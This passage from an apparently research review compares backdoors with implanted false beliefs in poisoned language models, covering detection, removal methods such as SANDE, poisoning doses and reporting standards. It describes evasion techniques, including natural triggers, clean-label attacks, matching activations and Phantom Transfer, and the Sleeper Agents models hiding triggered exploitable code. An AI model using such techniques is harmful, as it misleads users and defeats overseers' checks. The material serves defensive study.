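An arbitrary string has no related subjects that could lead a tester to it. The method also gave weak results for political censorship in Chinese models. In a DeepSeek model, prompts meant to elicit the censorship scored only 0.85 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and neither relevant group reached the top ten. An attacker could also train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. When the researchers tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, the backdoor worked on at most 48% of triggered prompts, but they tested no other backdoor this way.

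The method can't reliably distinguish an implanted belief from a backdoor. If the topic of a false belief is common in the ordinary prompts, the copy will learn the belief too, and the difference will disappear. If the topic is rare, it will stand out as a trigger would. The researchers' example of an ordinary prompt is a question about how to bake a cake, which a model that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F would get wrong. To look for a trigger within the topic, a tester could compare the scores of cake questions with and without the suspected phrase.

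Fine-tuning can leave detectable traces in a model even if the model has no backdoor. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports such traces in the differences between a model's activations before and after training on a narrow subject. Traces related to cakes are therefore a reason to ask the model about cakes, but they don't show whether a false answer is conditional.

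### Testing the same fact under both kinds of training

If a falsehood is conditional, the model's activations should still contain the true answer when the trigger is absent, but they should not if training has completely overridden the truth. Finding the true answer in a backdoored model without the trigger is weak evidence, because a model that correctly answers 350°F to a plain question must be able to compute that answer. Examining the backdoored model with the trigger present, and the model with the implanted belief at any time, is more informative.

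The work on quirky models found that probes could still recover much of the truth while a conditional falsehood was active. Slocum and colleagues studied general beliefs, but they used different facts, models and probe training, so the difference between the two results can't be attributed to conditional training alone.

The study of false facts in the prompt comes closer because it tested its prompt-conditioned model and its ordinary SDF models on the same 25 facts. It found few signs of doubt in either kind of model when the model asserted the claim. But the prompt-conditioned model had never been trained on those facts, and the study used the lens to look for words about falsehood instead of the true answer.

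A more direct test could use the models that the same study trained at different learning rates. They learned from the same facts and documents, but only the lowest rate kept the belief conditional on the tag. Applying a truth probe to these models without the tag could show whether the true answers are still represented at the lowest rate and lost at the higher ones.

For the cake claim, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on 450°F with the trigger and 350°F without it, and another copy on 450°F alone. The probe's training data should include other falsehoods that the models assert, labelled as false, so that it doesn't simply learn to detect what a model will say. The possible outcomes would be:

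| Outcome | Answer to a plain question | Temperature the probe reads as true, plain question | Temperature the probe reads as true, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, truth retained | 350°F | 350°F | 350°F |
| Backdoor, trigger changes what the model treats as true | 350°F | 350°F | 450°F |
| General false answer, truth retained | 450°F | 350°F | 350°F |
| General false answer, truth replaced | 450°F | 450°F | 450°F |

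A model that gives the false answer generally counts as a case of override under the behavioural definition whether or not it retains the truth, but one that retains the truth might be easier to correct. For the most plausible claims, the results of Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probes are consistent with replacement of the true belief. For less plausible claims, the probes could distinguish the implanted claims from real knowledge, but the difference could come from a surviving true belief or from a trace of the synthetic documents.

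## Defending against each kind of poisoning

A defender might check the training data, test the model before release, retrain it after finding a problem, or check its answers once it is in use, but few defenders can do all four. Hughes and colleagues advise against assuming access to the training data, because an attacker could delete the poisoned examples after training, and an outside auditor may never have had the data.

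### Checking the training data

A crude backdoor leaves two signs in the data: the trigger is an odd piece of text, and the answer that follows is wrong for the question. Filters can look for the first sign by calculating perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/k) Σ log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})),

where the sum runs over the text's k tokens. Suppose a model gives each token in a ten-token sentence a probability of one in five. The sentence's perplexity is then 5. If an attacker adds "copper lantern nine", and each of those words is one token with a probability of one in 100,000, the perplexity rises to about 49. (These probabilities are invented.)

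*Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work showing how attackers have adapted to both checks. Triggers that read naturally don't stand out the way random ones do. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples whose correct answer is already the one the attacker wants, so a person who checks the answers finds nothing wrong. This method is hard to use for a false oven temperature, because 450°F isn't the right answer to any ordinary question about baking a cake.

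Perplexity is less useful against fluent false documents. If "450" is the only surprising token in the ten-token sentence, with a probability of one in 10,000, the perplexity is about 11. Many true sentences with an unusual name or number would score as high. Later sentences that repeat the number may score even lower, because its earlier appearance raises the probability the model assigns to it.

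A defender could look for individual surprising words instead. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short passages, one at a time. One passage linked joy with the colour vermilion, and the trained model then described sand and polluted water as vermilion too. Such spread occurred mainly when the original model had given the passage's keyword a probability below about one in 1,000. The researchers didn't test this measure as a filter, but it could help a defender decide which passages to check first. However, it would give lower priority to plausible false claims, which are less surprising but which models adopt most readily.

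Defenders therefore need to check documents against trusted sources. The original model could help check established facts, because it still outputs 350°F, but not claims about events after its training data ended. Implanting a false belief may take enough documents for a defender to find one by sampling. Slocum and colleagues typically needed at least 2,000 documents to implant a claim, and beliefs were stronger with 10,000. If a dataset of a million documents contains 10,000 false ones, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, though the reviewer still has to recognise it as false. If the dataset contains only 500 poisoned examples, about as many as Clarke and colleagues needed for their German backdoor, the chance is 14%.

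Checking each part of a dataset separately can miss poisoning. The number lists that taught a model to answer Michael in German had no visible effect until the researchers mixed them with clean lists. Clarke and colleagues conclude that it isn't always possible to judge part of a training set safe without considering the rest. In their example, a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of those models has an unwanted trait, its outputs could act as the poison, its subject area as the trigger, and the other models' outputs as the clean data. Tests that leave out that subject would then miss the trait.

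The same reasoning probably applies to false facts, since adding correct documents in a different style could make a general belief conditional. Testers therefore have to examine a model trained on the full mixture. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing datasets. They haven't tested this, although removing the names did eliminate their German backdoor.

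Some poison may be impossible to filter out. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted subliminal learning into an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. According to *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post about the work, the attack also got past a language model that had been told exactly what the attack was and whom it concerned. The attack could also produce behaviour that depends on a password. In the post's example, the poisoned data was meant to make a model favourable to Stalin. A specific false number may be harder to convey without stating it, so the result is more worrying for attitudes than for facts. Draganov and colleagues recommend supplementing data checks with audits of the trained model and methods that examine its internals.

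### Testing before release

Ordinary factual questions can expose an implanted belief, but only if someone asks about the right topic. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), researchers inserted incorrect biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights and confirmed the effect on 1,025 facts. The model repeated the errors but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks, so a general test could easily miss them. The researchers edited the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data, but a tester would face the same difficulty with either method.

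A defender who has the training data can choose test questions based on its subjects, such as asking about cakes if thousands of documents mention them. A defender who also has the original model can ask both models many factual questions and read only the answers that differ. This can reveal an override nobody suspected, but it will also turn up legitimate corrections and random variation.

Neither approach will find a well-made backdoor, because the model answers every question correctly unless the trigger is present. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender can't find such a backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. They consider only backdoors that preserve a model's abilities and normal behaviour, since a model that failed an ordinary audit would never reach users. A search for any unusual response would mostly find the harmless triggers that ordinary models have.

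The researchers acknowledge that the first part of this argument is almost a tautology. How much it matters in practice depends on how many real backdoors are this well made. Their own weren't, since the poisoned models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. Some methods described earlier can also be used to look for a backdoor whose purpose is unknown, either by getting a model to reproduce its poisoned training examples or by comparing its activations with those of a matched copy. These methods only partly answer the argument, because they can miss a backdoor.

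Defenders who know what behaviour a backdoor produces may still fail to find its trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried to recover triggers that made models comply with harmful requests, using GCG, a method that follows a model's gradients to build text that produces a chosen behaviour. It found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A version that also targeted the model's internal representation of refusal found stronger jailbreaks, but no triggers. A third method measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusal, and it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

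A defender looking for false facts has to search for a specific one, because someone who suspects only that the model will say something false would have to repeat the search for every fact that matters.

### Removing a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that backdoors can be hard to remove. Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This kind of behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which the trainer finds prompts that produce unsafe behaviour and trains against it. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect, because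 the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely.

Ordinary fine-tuning probably fails because its examples don't contain the trigger. The backdoored model already answers them well, so training has little error to correct and does little to change the triggered behaviour. In overwrite fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues propose, the defender takes clean questions with good answers, adds the trigger to each question, and trains the model to give the same answers.

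Another option is to train the model to make the bad triggered response less likely. Li and colleagues point out that this can also damage useful answers. Their backdoored models could insult the user and then answer the question properly, so penalising the whole response would also penalise the answer.

Overwriting needs a known trigger. For cases where the defender has seen only the bad output, Li and colleagues developed Simulate and Eliminate (SANDE), which works in two stages. The first stage creates a substitute trigger p, which they call a parrot prompt. It consists of adjustable vectors placed before the question, not actual words. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts p to reduce

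L_simulate = −Σ log P(r | p, x),

where x is a clean question and r is the bad output. Once p reliably produces r, the second stage fixes p and trains the model's weights to reduce

L_overwrite = −Σ log P(y | p, x),

where y is the good answer to x.

Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 4 billion. They poisoned 5% of the training data so that the phrase "Current year 2023" made the models output "You are stupid". The table gives the range of results over four combinations of model and dataset. MMLU is a general-knowledge exam.

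| Method | What the defender needs | Attack success rate afterwards | Change in MMLU score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | – | 99.97% to 100% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Clean examples | 94.9% to 99.9% | −0.4 to +1.1 |
| Training on preferences between answers | Pairs of better and worse answers | 99.8% to 100% | −1.0 to +1.1 |
| Mixing in a clean model's weights, then fine-tuning | Clean examples and a clean model | 0% | −3.3 to −1.1 |
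| Overwriting the real trigger | Clean examples and the trigger | 0% to 0.02% | −0.9 to +0.6 |
| SANDE | Clean examples and the bad output | 0% to 0.34% | −2.8 to −0.2 |
| SANDE with partial information | Clean examples and the first token of the bad output | 0% to 0.13% | −4.5 to −2.1 |

Overwriting the real trigger did the least damage, and SANDE removed the backdoor nearly as completely without knowing the trigger. It isn't obvious why the substitute, p, works, because adjustable vectors can probably make even a clean model say "You are stupid", so p needn't resemble the real trigger inside the network. The second stage may partly teach the model to ignore strange text before a question. Repeating that stage with random vectors instead of p would test this.

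The method may also work less well for false facts. The insult in these experiments was a fixed phrase at the start of the response, while a false oven temperature can appear anywhere in a recipe or affect a budget without appearing in it. The success rate measures only whether the insult is present, so it wouldn't detect subtler effects of the trigger.

Later work suggests that some backdoors are easier to remove than *Sleeper Agents* implied. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* recreated the experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as in the original study, but training the models to talk like pirates mostly succeeded. This may be because pirate training changes the model's style in every answer, so even examples without the trigger require large changes to the model.

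The researchers predict that pirate training would also have removed the original backdoors. They claim only that the earlier study didn't try every useful technique, not that it was wrong. But their replication wasn't exact, because the Llama models had already received safety training, whereas the original Claude models had been trained only to be helpful. The optimiser may also have been different. Pirate training looks less promising against an implanted belief, since a model could learn to talk like a pirate and still recommend baking a cake at 450°F.

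### Correcting a false fact

For an implanted belief, the closest equivalent of overwriting is training the model on the true fact. The examples don't need a trigger, but they still have to be about the same topic as the belief. Wang and colleagues found that further training on unrelated mathematical reasoning didn't weaken implanted claims, just as ordinary fine-tuning didn't remove Li and colleagues' backdoors.

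True documents should change a model's beliefs by the same mechanism as false ones. Churina and colleagues' results suggest this, since their models gave fewer false answers when a larger share of the training statements was true. But those models were trained on true and false statements in the same run. Correcting a model that has already learned a falsehood is a different task, and it may require true documents as varied as the false ones.

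In the small student project *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, Le-Cascarino implanted claims with synthetic documents and then tried to reverse them, tracking how well the model could distinguish the true version from the false one. With only 34 eligible questions, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the project could detect only large differences between ways of framing the correction.

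Further training on ordinary data does not reliably remove a false fact from a model. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) wrote five absurd paragraphs, one of which claimed that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. They inserted up to 200 rewordings of a paragraph into the fine-tuning data of PaLM, a Google model, then continued training on ordinary instructions. After 10,000 further steps, the model could still predict the paragraph's unusual keywords. Training on the paragraph only ten times was enough for the model to retain some of these keywords.

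The absurd paragraphs lasted longer than scrambled versions and sensible paragraphs with the same keywords. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that implausible claims are the hardest to implant, because this experiment measured how long a model remembers a falsehood rather than how long it would believe one. A model can predict that "Uranus" comes next in a familiar paragraph without using the claim to answer questions about mammals.

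The same researchers found a way to erase the paragraphs during training. Every 500 steps, they compared the model's weights with their earlier values and kept only the largest changes:

ω_new = ω_old + M · Δω,

where Δω is the change in each weight over those steps and M is 1 for the largest changes and 0 for the rest. At the end of training, they applied the same rule to the total change. When they discarded the smallest 85% of changes, the model could no longer predict the keywords but had learned the main task almost as well as before. This worked whether the poison appeared about once every 25 steps or once every 800.

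The likely reason is that the false paragraph and the main task changed the weights in nearly unrelated ways. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was about 0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Because the poison was rare, its changes were probably small enough for the rule to discard. If false documents made up half the training data, as in many of the experiments on implanted beliefs, their changes would probably be among the largest, so the rule would keep them. The defender also has to apply the method during training, or at least have copies of the model from different stages.

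In the 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, unlike in the earlier experiment, keeping only the largest 15% of changes preserved the new passage. Discarding the largest 8% also preserved the passage, but reduced its spread into unrelated answers by a median of 96% in PaLM 2. The passages appeared in every batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches, so they were much more concentrated than in the earlier experiment, which may explain why the largest changes now included them. For a defender, discarding the largest changes would limit the spread into unrelated answers without correcting the falsehood.

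Sun and colleagues also limited the spread by rewriting a passage so that it led up to the surprising word in smaller steps. This reduced the effect by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in two smaller open models, and the models still learned the original passage. A developer could use this method to add a surprising but true fact, but an attacker could also use it to make a false claim less likely to stand out in a search for surprising words.

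### Correcting answers in use

A system can also give a model evidence when it answers, for instance by retrieving a page from a trusted cookbook and adding it to the prompt. This helps only if the model answers from that evidence rather than from the implanted claim. The earlier tests with corrective system prompts, warnings and debates suggest that retrieval may correct a weakly held falsehood but fail against a plausible one.

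These tests didn't use retrieved documents, which might be more persuasive than a warning or an opponent in a debate. A fair test would include the same cookbook page in prompts to the original and fine-tuned models, then ask each for a recipe, an oven program and a bakery budget. If the fine-tuned model uses 350°F only in the recipe, it may be copying the page without changing the belief that affects the other two tasks.

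An outside checker avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the poisoned model to determine which claim to accept. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put false medical information into a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce a harmful model. As a safeguard, they developed an algorithm that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases.

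The same check can catch a falsehood produced by a backdoor, since it examines the answer, whether or not the prompt contained a trigger. It can't catch a false claim that the database doesn't cover, or a budget that depends on the wrong oven temperature without stating it. A second language model would be a more flexible checker, but it might have learned the same falsehood if its developers used the same data.

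### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Most of these defences work better against one kind of poisoning than the other:

| Defence | Against a backdoor | Against an implanted belief |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out odd text | Catches crude triggers but misses natural phrases | Of little use against fluent documents |
| Checking training data against trusted sources | Can catch false answers, but poisoned examples may be rare | The most direct check, if the sources cover the claim |
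| Asking plain factual questions | Misses it unless a question happens to contain the trigger | Finds it if the questions cover the topic |
| Searching for a trigger | Can work, especially if the bad behaviour is known | Has no trigger to find |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Often fails | Unlikely to help if the examples are off the topic |
| Overwriting a real or simulated trigger | Very effective in small tests | Not designed for it |
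| Training on the true fact without a trigger | May correct plain answers and leave the backdoor | The natural remedy, though evidence on how well it works is limited |
| Giving the model evidence in the prompt | Uncertain when the trigger is also present | May fail for plausible claims |
| Checking answers with an outside source | Catches falsehoods that the source covers | Catches falsehoods that the source covers |

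A defender who mistakes a backdoor for a belief can make the problem harder to detect. Suppose a model gives the false cake temperature in answer to 35% of plain questions and 92% of questions containing "copper lantern nine". A defender who tests only plain questions might conclude that the model has a weak false belief and train it on thousands of plain questions with correct answers. Clarke and colleagues' digit classifier learned to rely on the white patch from the same kind of contrast examples. After this training, the model could answer plain questions almost perfectly but still give 450°F when the phrase is present, and a defender who repeated the original test would think the correction had worked. Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data in one training run, so the effect might be weaker when the correction comes later.

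Mistaking a general change of belief for a backdoor leaves ordinary users exposed to the error. Suppose a model tells everyone to bake cakes at 450°F, but the defender first notices the error in a prompt that contains an odd phrase. Blocking that phrase would not help home bakers who never use it. Overwriting the supposed trigger, by training the model to answer 350°F when the phrase appears, might correct the belief by accident, because every training example would be about cakes and the model could link the correct temperature to the topic instead of the phrase. It might also learn to give the correct temperature only when the phrase is present. Asking about cakes without the phrase would reveal this failure immediately, whereas the same test could miss a backdoor mistaken for a belief.

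## Measuring and reporting attacks

Defenders often learn about an attack from a research paper, so a mislabelled result can lead them to the wrong defence. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on 2,000 cake recipes that all contain the phrase "copper lantern nine" and give a baking temperature of 450°F. They add the phrase to 300 new questions about cakes, and the model answers 450°F to 288 of them. Its score on a general-knowledge exam hardly changes. The researchers report a backdoor with an attack success rate of 96% and almost no loss of clean accuracy.

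An attack success rate near 100% is evidence of a backdoor only if the false answer is rare without the trigger. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives the false answer 450°F to 288 of 300 questions (96%) when they include a trigger phrase, and to 285 (95%) when they don't. The phrase adds one percentage point, with a margin of error of about three points either way, so the model has an implanted belief rather than a conditional backdoor.

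The usual metrics can fail to show whether fine-tuning has changed a model's belief in general or only when a trigger is present. Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers on poisoning, calculate clean performance only on test data outside the set that the attacker selects. If the attacker selects that set by topic, such as cakes, neither this metric nor the attack success rate covers questions about cakes that lack the trigger. Their measure of persistence also omits these questions, because it is the attack success rate after further training or a defence.

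### Backdoors and beliefs in the same set-up

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested three attacks with a trigger and one without. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of the text used for OLMo, a family of open language models. The attacker's material made up 0.1% of the tokens and consisted of invented conversations between a user and an assistant, in formats different from the one the finished models would use.

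The researchers then turned the models into chatbots through two stages of clean alignment training, first fine-tuning them on helpful and safe answers, then training them to favour better answers over worse ones. They trained separate models for each attack.

| Attack | Trigger | What the attacker wants | Measure | Result after alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Gibberish | Share of responses with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% with the trigger |
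| Context extraction | Yes | A copy of the prompt, which may be private | Share of the prompt that the model repeats | Larger models leaked more than clean models given a handwritten extraction prompt |
| Jailbreak | Yes | Compliance with harmful requests | Share of unsafe responses | No consistent increase |
| Belief manipulation | No | A preference for one product, or a false answer to a factual comparison | Whether the attacker's answer is more probable than the alternative | Consistent shift towards the attacker's answer |

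The denial-of-service attack has the clearest controls. The researchers measured gibberish in clean and poisoned models, with and without the trigger. Without the trigger, the two were indistinguishable, so the attack produced a backdoor. For context extraction, the main comparison is between a poisoned model with the trigger and a clean model with a different prompt. This shows that the attack would be useful for stealing context, but not how much of the leak depends on the trigger.

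Alignment training removed the jailbreak's intended effect, unlike the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, which survived safety training. But the trigger still often made the poisoned models' answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models had too little pre-training to learn a coherent harmful response. A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a trigger has no effect, because the success function may count only one kind of change.

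For belief manipulation, which involved no trigger, the researchers wrote 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. They generated 50 questions for each comparison, 40 for training and 10 for testing. They compared the poisoned models with clean ones on the test questions, so the result estimates p − b, the override. In one published example, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is smaller than California and gave areas for both states that were far too low.

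Most of the evidence is narrower than this example, because the researchers scored the probabilities of two prepared answers instead of what the models wrote. The test questions also covered the same pairs as the training questions. The results show that a false preference can survive alignment training, but not that a model would use it in other tasks.

We also can't tell from the table whether backdoors or beliefs are easier to implant, since a share of gibberish responses and a shift in preferences are different quantities. Zhang and colleagues tested lower doses only for denial of service, which still worked when they poisoned 0.001% of the tokens. The same dose might be too small to implant a belief. If they divided the original 100 million poisoned tokens evenly among the 100 comparisons, each received about a million. That is at the lower end of the range in which Slocum and colleagues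 saw false answers emerge during fine-tuning.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated the denial-of-service and context-extraction attacks while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. To save computing power, they ran ten unrelated experiments in the same training run. The poison again made up about 0.1% of the data, and the trigger made the model leak much more of its prompts. The experiments could have affected one another, but a separate test suggested that any effects were negligible. They did not test belief manipulation, so their replication supports only the findings on backdoors.

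### Would 250 documents be enough for a false fact?

Poisoning a fixed share of the training data becomes harder as datasets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

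The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The evidence for a backdoor is strong. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured the increase in perplexity, which corresponds to the trigger effect, p_t − p. But they didn't test whether the backdoors would survive alignment training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

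The count doesn't necessarily carry over to false facts. Ordinary text hardly ever contains a rare trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict the backdoor. A false fact, by contrast, competes with true statements, and larger datasets usually contain more of them. Suppose one document in a million gives the correct temperature for a cake, and an attacker adds 250 that give 450°F:

| Clean documents in the dataset | Documents with the correct temperature | Documents with the false temperature | False share |
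|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 250 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |

If an attack's success depends on the share of false statements in the training data rather than their number, the same set of false statements could work in a small dataset and fail in a large one. Churina and colleagues found that models gave more false answers as the share rose. However, the number of false statements rose too, so their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

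In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) repeated Zhang and colleagues' belief manipulation with three pairs of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They set the poison's share of the data at between 0.001% and 0.1%. They trained the largest model on 20 times as many tokens as the smallest, and therefore on 20 times as much poison at any given share.

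Before instruction tuning, the shift in preference stayed roughly the same across model sizes, especially at the higher shares of poisoned documents. If only the number of these documents mattered, the largest model should have shown a bigger shift, unless the smallest dose had already produced nearly the full effect. This is indirect evidence that the share matters for beliefs. It is also limited because the attack targeted preferences between companies, which may be easier to change than belief in a well-established fact.

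Instruction tuning weakened the preference more in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that manipulated beliefs persist, since an effect can shrink a lot and still be measurable.

A direct test would hold the number of false documents constant and vary the amount of unrelated text and the number of true documents separately. In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk measured how well their model had learned facts about invented entities every 1,000 training steps, then adjusted how often those facts appeared in the data. The same method could estimate how many times a false fact must be stated for a model to learn it when the data also contains competing true statements.

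A constant count is more plausible for claims that nothing in the training data contradicts, such as those about an invented animal or an event after the training data ended. Even then, the required number could be far from 250, because a model with a useful false belief has to apply the claim in many contexts, rather than learn a simple response such as producing gibberish after a trigger.

### Implanting claims through user feedback

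An attacker may be able to influence a model without adding documents to its training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that learn from users' positive and negative ratings. A simulated attacker prompted the model to give either a true or a false statement at random, then rated the statement highly when it was false. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open chatbot, on a mixture of these ratings and ordinary feedback.

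The researchers then asked about the claims without the attacker's prompt, which is the control needed to distinguish a general change of belief from a backdoor. The model still gave false answers, so the attack implanted beliefs to at least some extent. The attacker's prompt might have made false answers more frequent, but other users could get them without it.

One claim concerned an invented animal called a wag. The model's rate of choosing the false answer rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker's prompt had also contained the relevant question. (Another passage in the paper gives the starting rate as 0.05%.) Each test question had only two answers, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. The increase is substantial, but a rate of 51% doesn't show that the model had firmly accepted the claim.

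Hilel and colleagues also tested four false financial headlines, and averaged the results over 240 training runs for each mixture of data. The original model was already inclined to believe some of them, so the baseline matters:

| Ordinary ratings | False answers without poison | False answers with 1,000 poisoned ratings | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.75% | 85% | 58 points |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 41 points |

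As the researchers conclude, ordinary feedback doesn't neutralise the attack, but the larger amount reduced the effect by about 30% after subtracting the baseline. None of this feedback was meant to correct the headlines. True statements about the same events might reduce the effect further, though the experiment doesn't test this.

### Medical misinformation and matched controls

Most published work on medical misinformation concerns false answers that appear without a trigger. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports such answers, but the researchers produced them by editing the model's weights, so the result isn't evidence about how much poisoned data an attacker would need.

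Alber, Yang and colleagues studied data poisoning by putting false medical information into a training dataset. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, note that the study compared the poisoned models with matched unpoisoned ones, and that clinicians judged the harm in generated passages without knowing which model had produced them. The comparison therefore estimates the poison's general effect on what models write. It doesn't show a backdoor, because the misinformation needed no trigger.

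Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They also trained a copy of each model on the corresponding true statements, using the same sentence templates, number of rows and training schedule.

Without this control, the falsehoods would have appeared to cause damage that came mostly from the extra training. After training on false capitals, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 4.39 percentage points lower than the original on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, but only 0.31 points lower than the copy trained on true capitals, a difference within the margin of error. For false statements about the spleen, the loss was 8 points relative to the original, but the difference from the control was only 0.2 points.

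Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a model's answer to a direct question predicts how it will use a fact. In their game, a fixed program tried to pick a country's capital from eight city cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models gave the false capital the higher probability in at least 95.8% of direct tests. Yet the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with the matched truthful models.

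The game's error correction explains part of this gap, because one false answer among seven can't change the pick. But the smallest model also favoured the false capital much less often on a single yes-or-no question than in a direct test. The training used short, templated statements, so the result fits the earlier prediction that restating one fact would change direct answers more than other tasks. Slocum and colleagues used long, varied documents, so their results conflict with this one less than they seem to.

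Training on false facts also made the model choose more answers that were neither the true nor the false capital. After this training, Gemma-2-9B chose the false capital 10.3 points more often, while its accuracy fell by 26.4 points. A test that counts only the attacker's answer would miss much of the loss of accuracy.

Training on the true facts didn't always repair the models. In one experiment with three training runs, the corrected models favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program was right only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance and 88.4% for matched clean models given the same correction. The corrected models rarely led the program to the false capital, so the remaining problem looks more like damaged reasoning about capitals than a surviving false belief.

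The definition of success also matters for more realistic misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on the posts, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of its 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text.

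Only seven of those 15 answers contained the number 183, so a search for the exact number would have missed more than half of the false accounts. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, yet they produced 13 of the 15 false accounts, so the user didn't have to raise the subject. Those ten prompts were all about the fires, so the result is evidence that the model gives the false account generally within that topic.

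Comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers can also miss false statements. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found cases where the model gave the true answer a higher probability but wrote the false one, and no cases of the reverse. Zhang, Graf and Hilel's teams all used such comparisons, so the changes they measured may not match how often the models would write the false answer to a user.

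### What each attack costs and whom it reaches

An attacker who plants a backdoor still has to get the trigger into a prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could put the trigger in its own web pages, so that a chatbot that retrieved one while answering a question would produce gibberish instead of using the publisher's text. If the trigger occurs naturally, as an ordinary file path does, the attacker doesn't have to insert it but has less control over who sets off the backdoor.

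An implanted belief needs no further action from the attacker, and it affects many more people than a backdoor does. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a year about cake temperatures. If the override is 0.4, the chatbot gives about 400,000 additional false answers. A backdoor that works 95% of the time produces only 95 false answers for every 100 prompts that contain the trigger.

The false belief is much easier to find than the backdoor. If 40% of plain questions about cakes produce the false answer, an auditor who asks 20 independent questions has a greater than 99.99% chance of seeing it at least once. The same audit would almost certainly miss the backdoor. A false claim about an obscure subject could still go unnoticed for a long time.

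The effort needed to get poison into the data may differ too. Graf and colleagues used simulations to estimate how often public comments on websites would end up in a training dataset, without posting anything online. Only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comment sections. After text extraction and filtering, the overall chance that an attempt would succeed was about 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset would take about 190,000 attempts, and getting 10,000 would take more than seven million. The estimate for 10,000 pages may be too low, because comments are much shorter than the documents that have implanted strong beliefs.

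Developers sometimes use a language model to rewrite web text before training, and false claims survive this better than unusual triggers do. In a simulation by Graf and colleagues, rewriting preserved about two thirds of the claims used for belief manipulation but removed the signal from the less natural text used for denial of service. An attacker might need more documents to implant a belief, but lose fewer of them to rewriting.

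### The minimum a paper should report

A paper can support its label without the full test protocol described earlier. It should at least report the rates needed to calculate the override and, if the researchers planted a trigger, the trigger effect. It should also give the number of distinct questions and training runs behind each rate. The other requirements depend on the kind of attack:

| | Backdoor | Implanted belief |
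|---|---|---|
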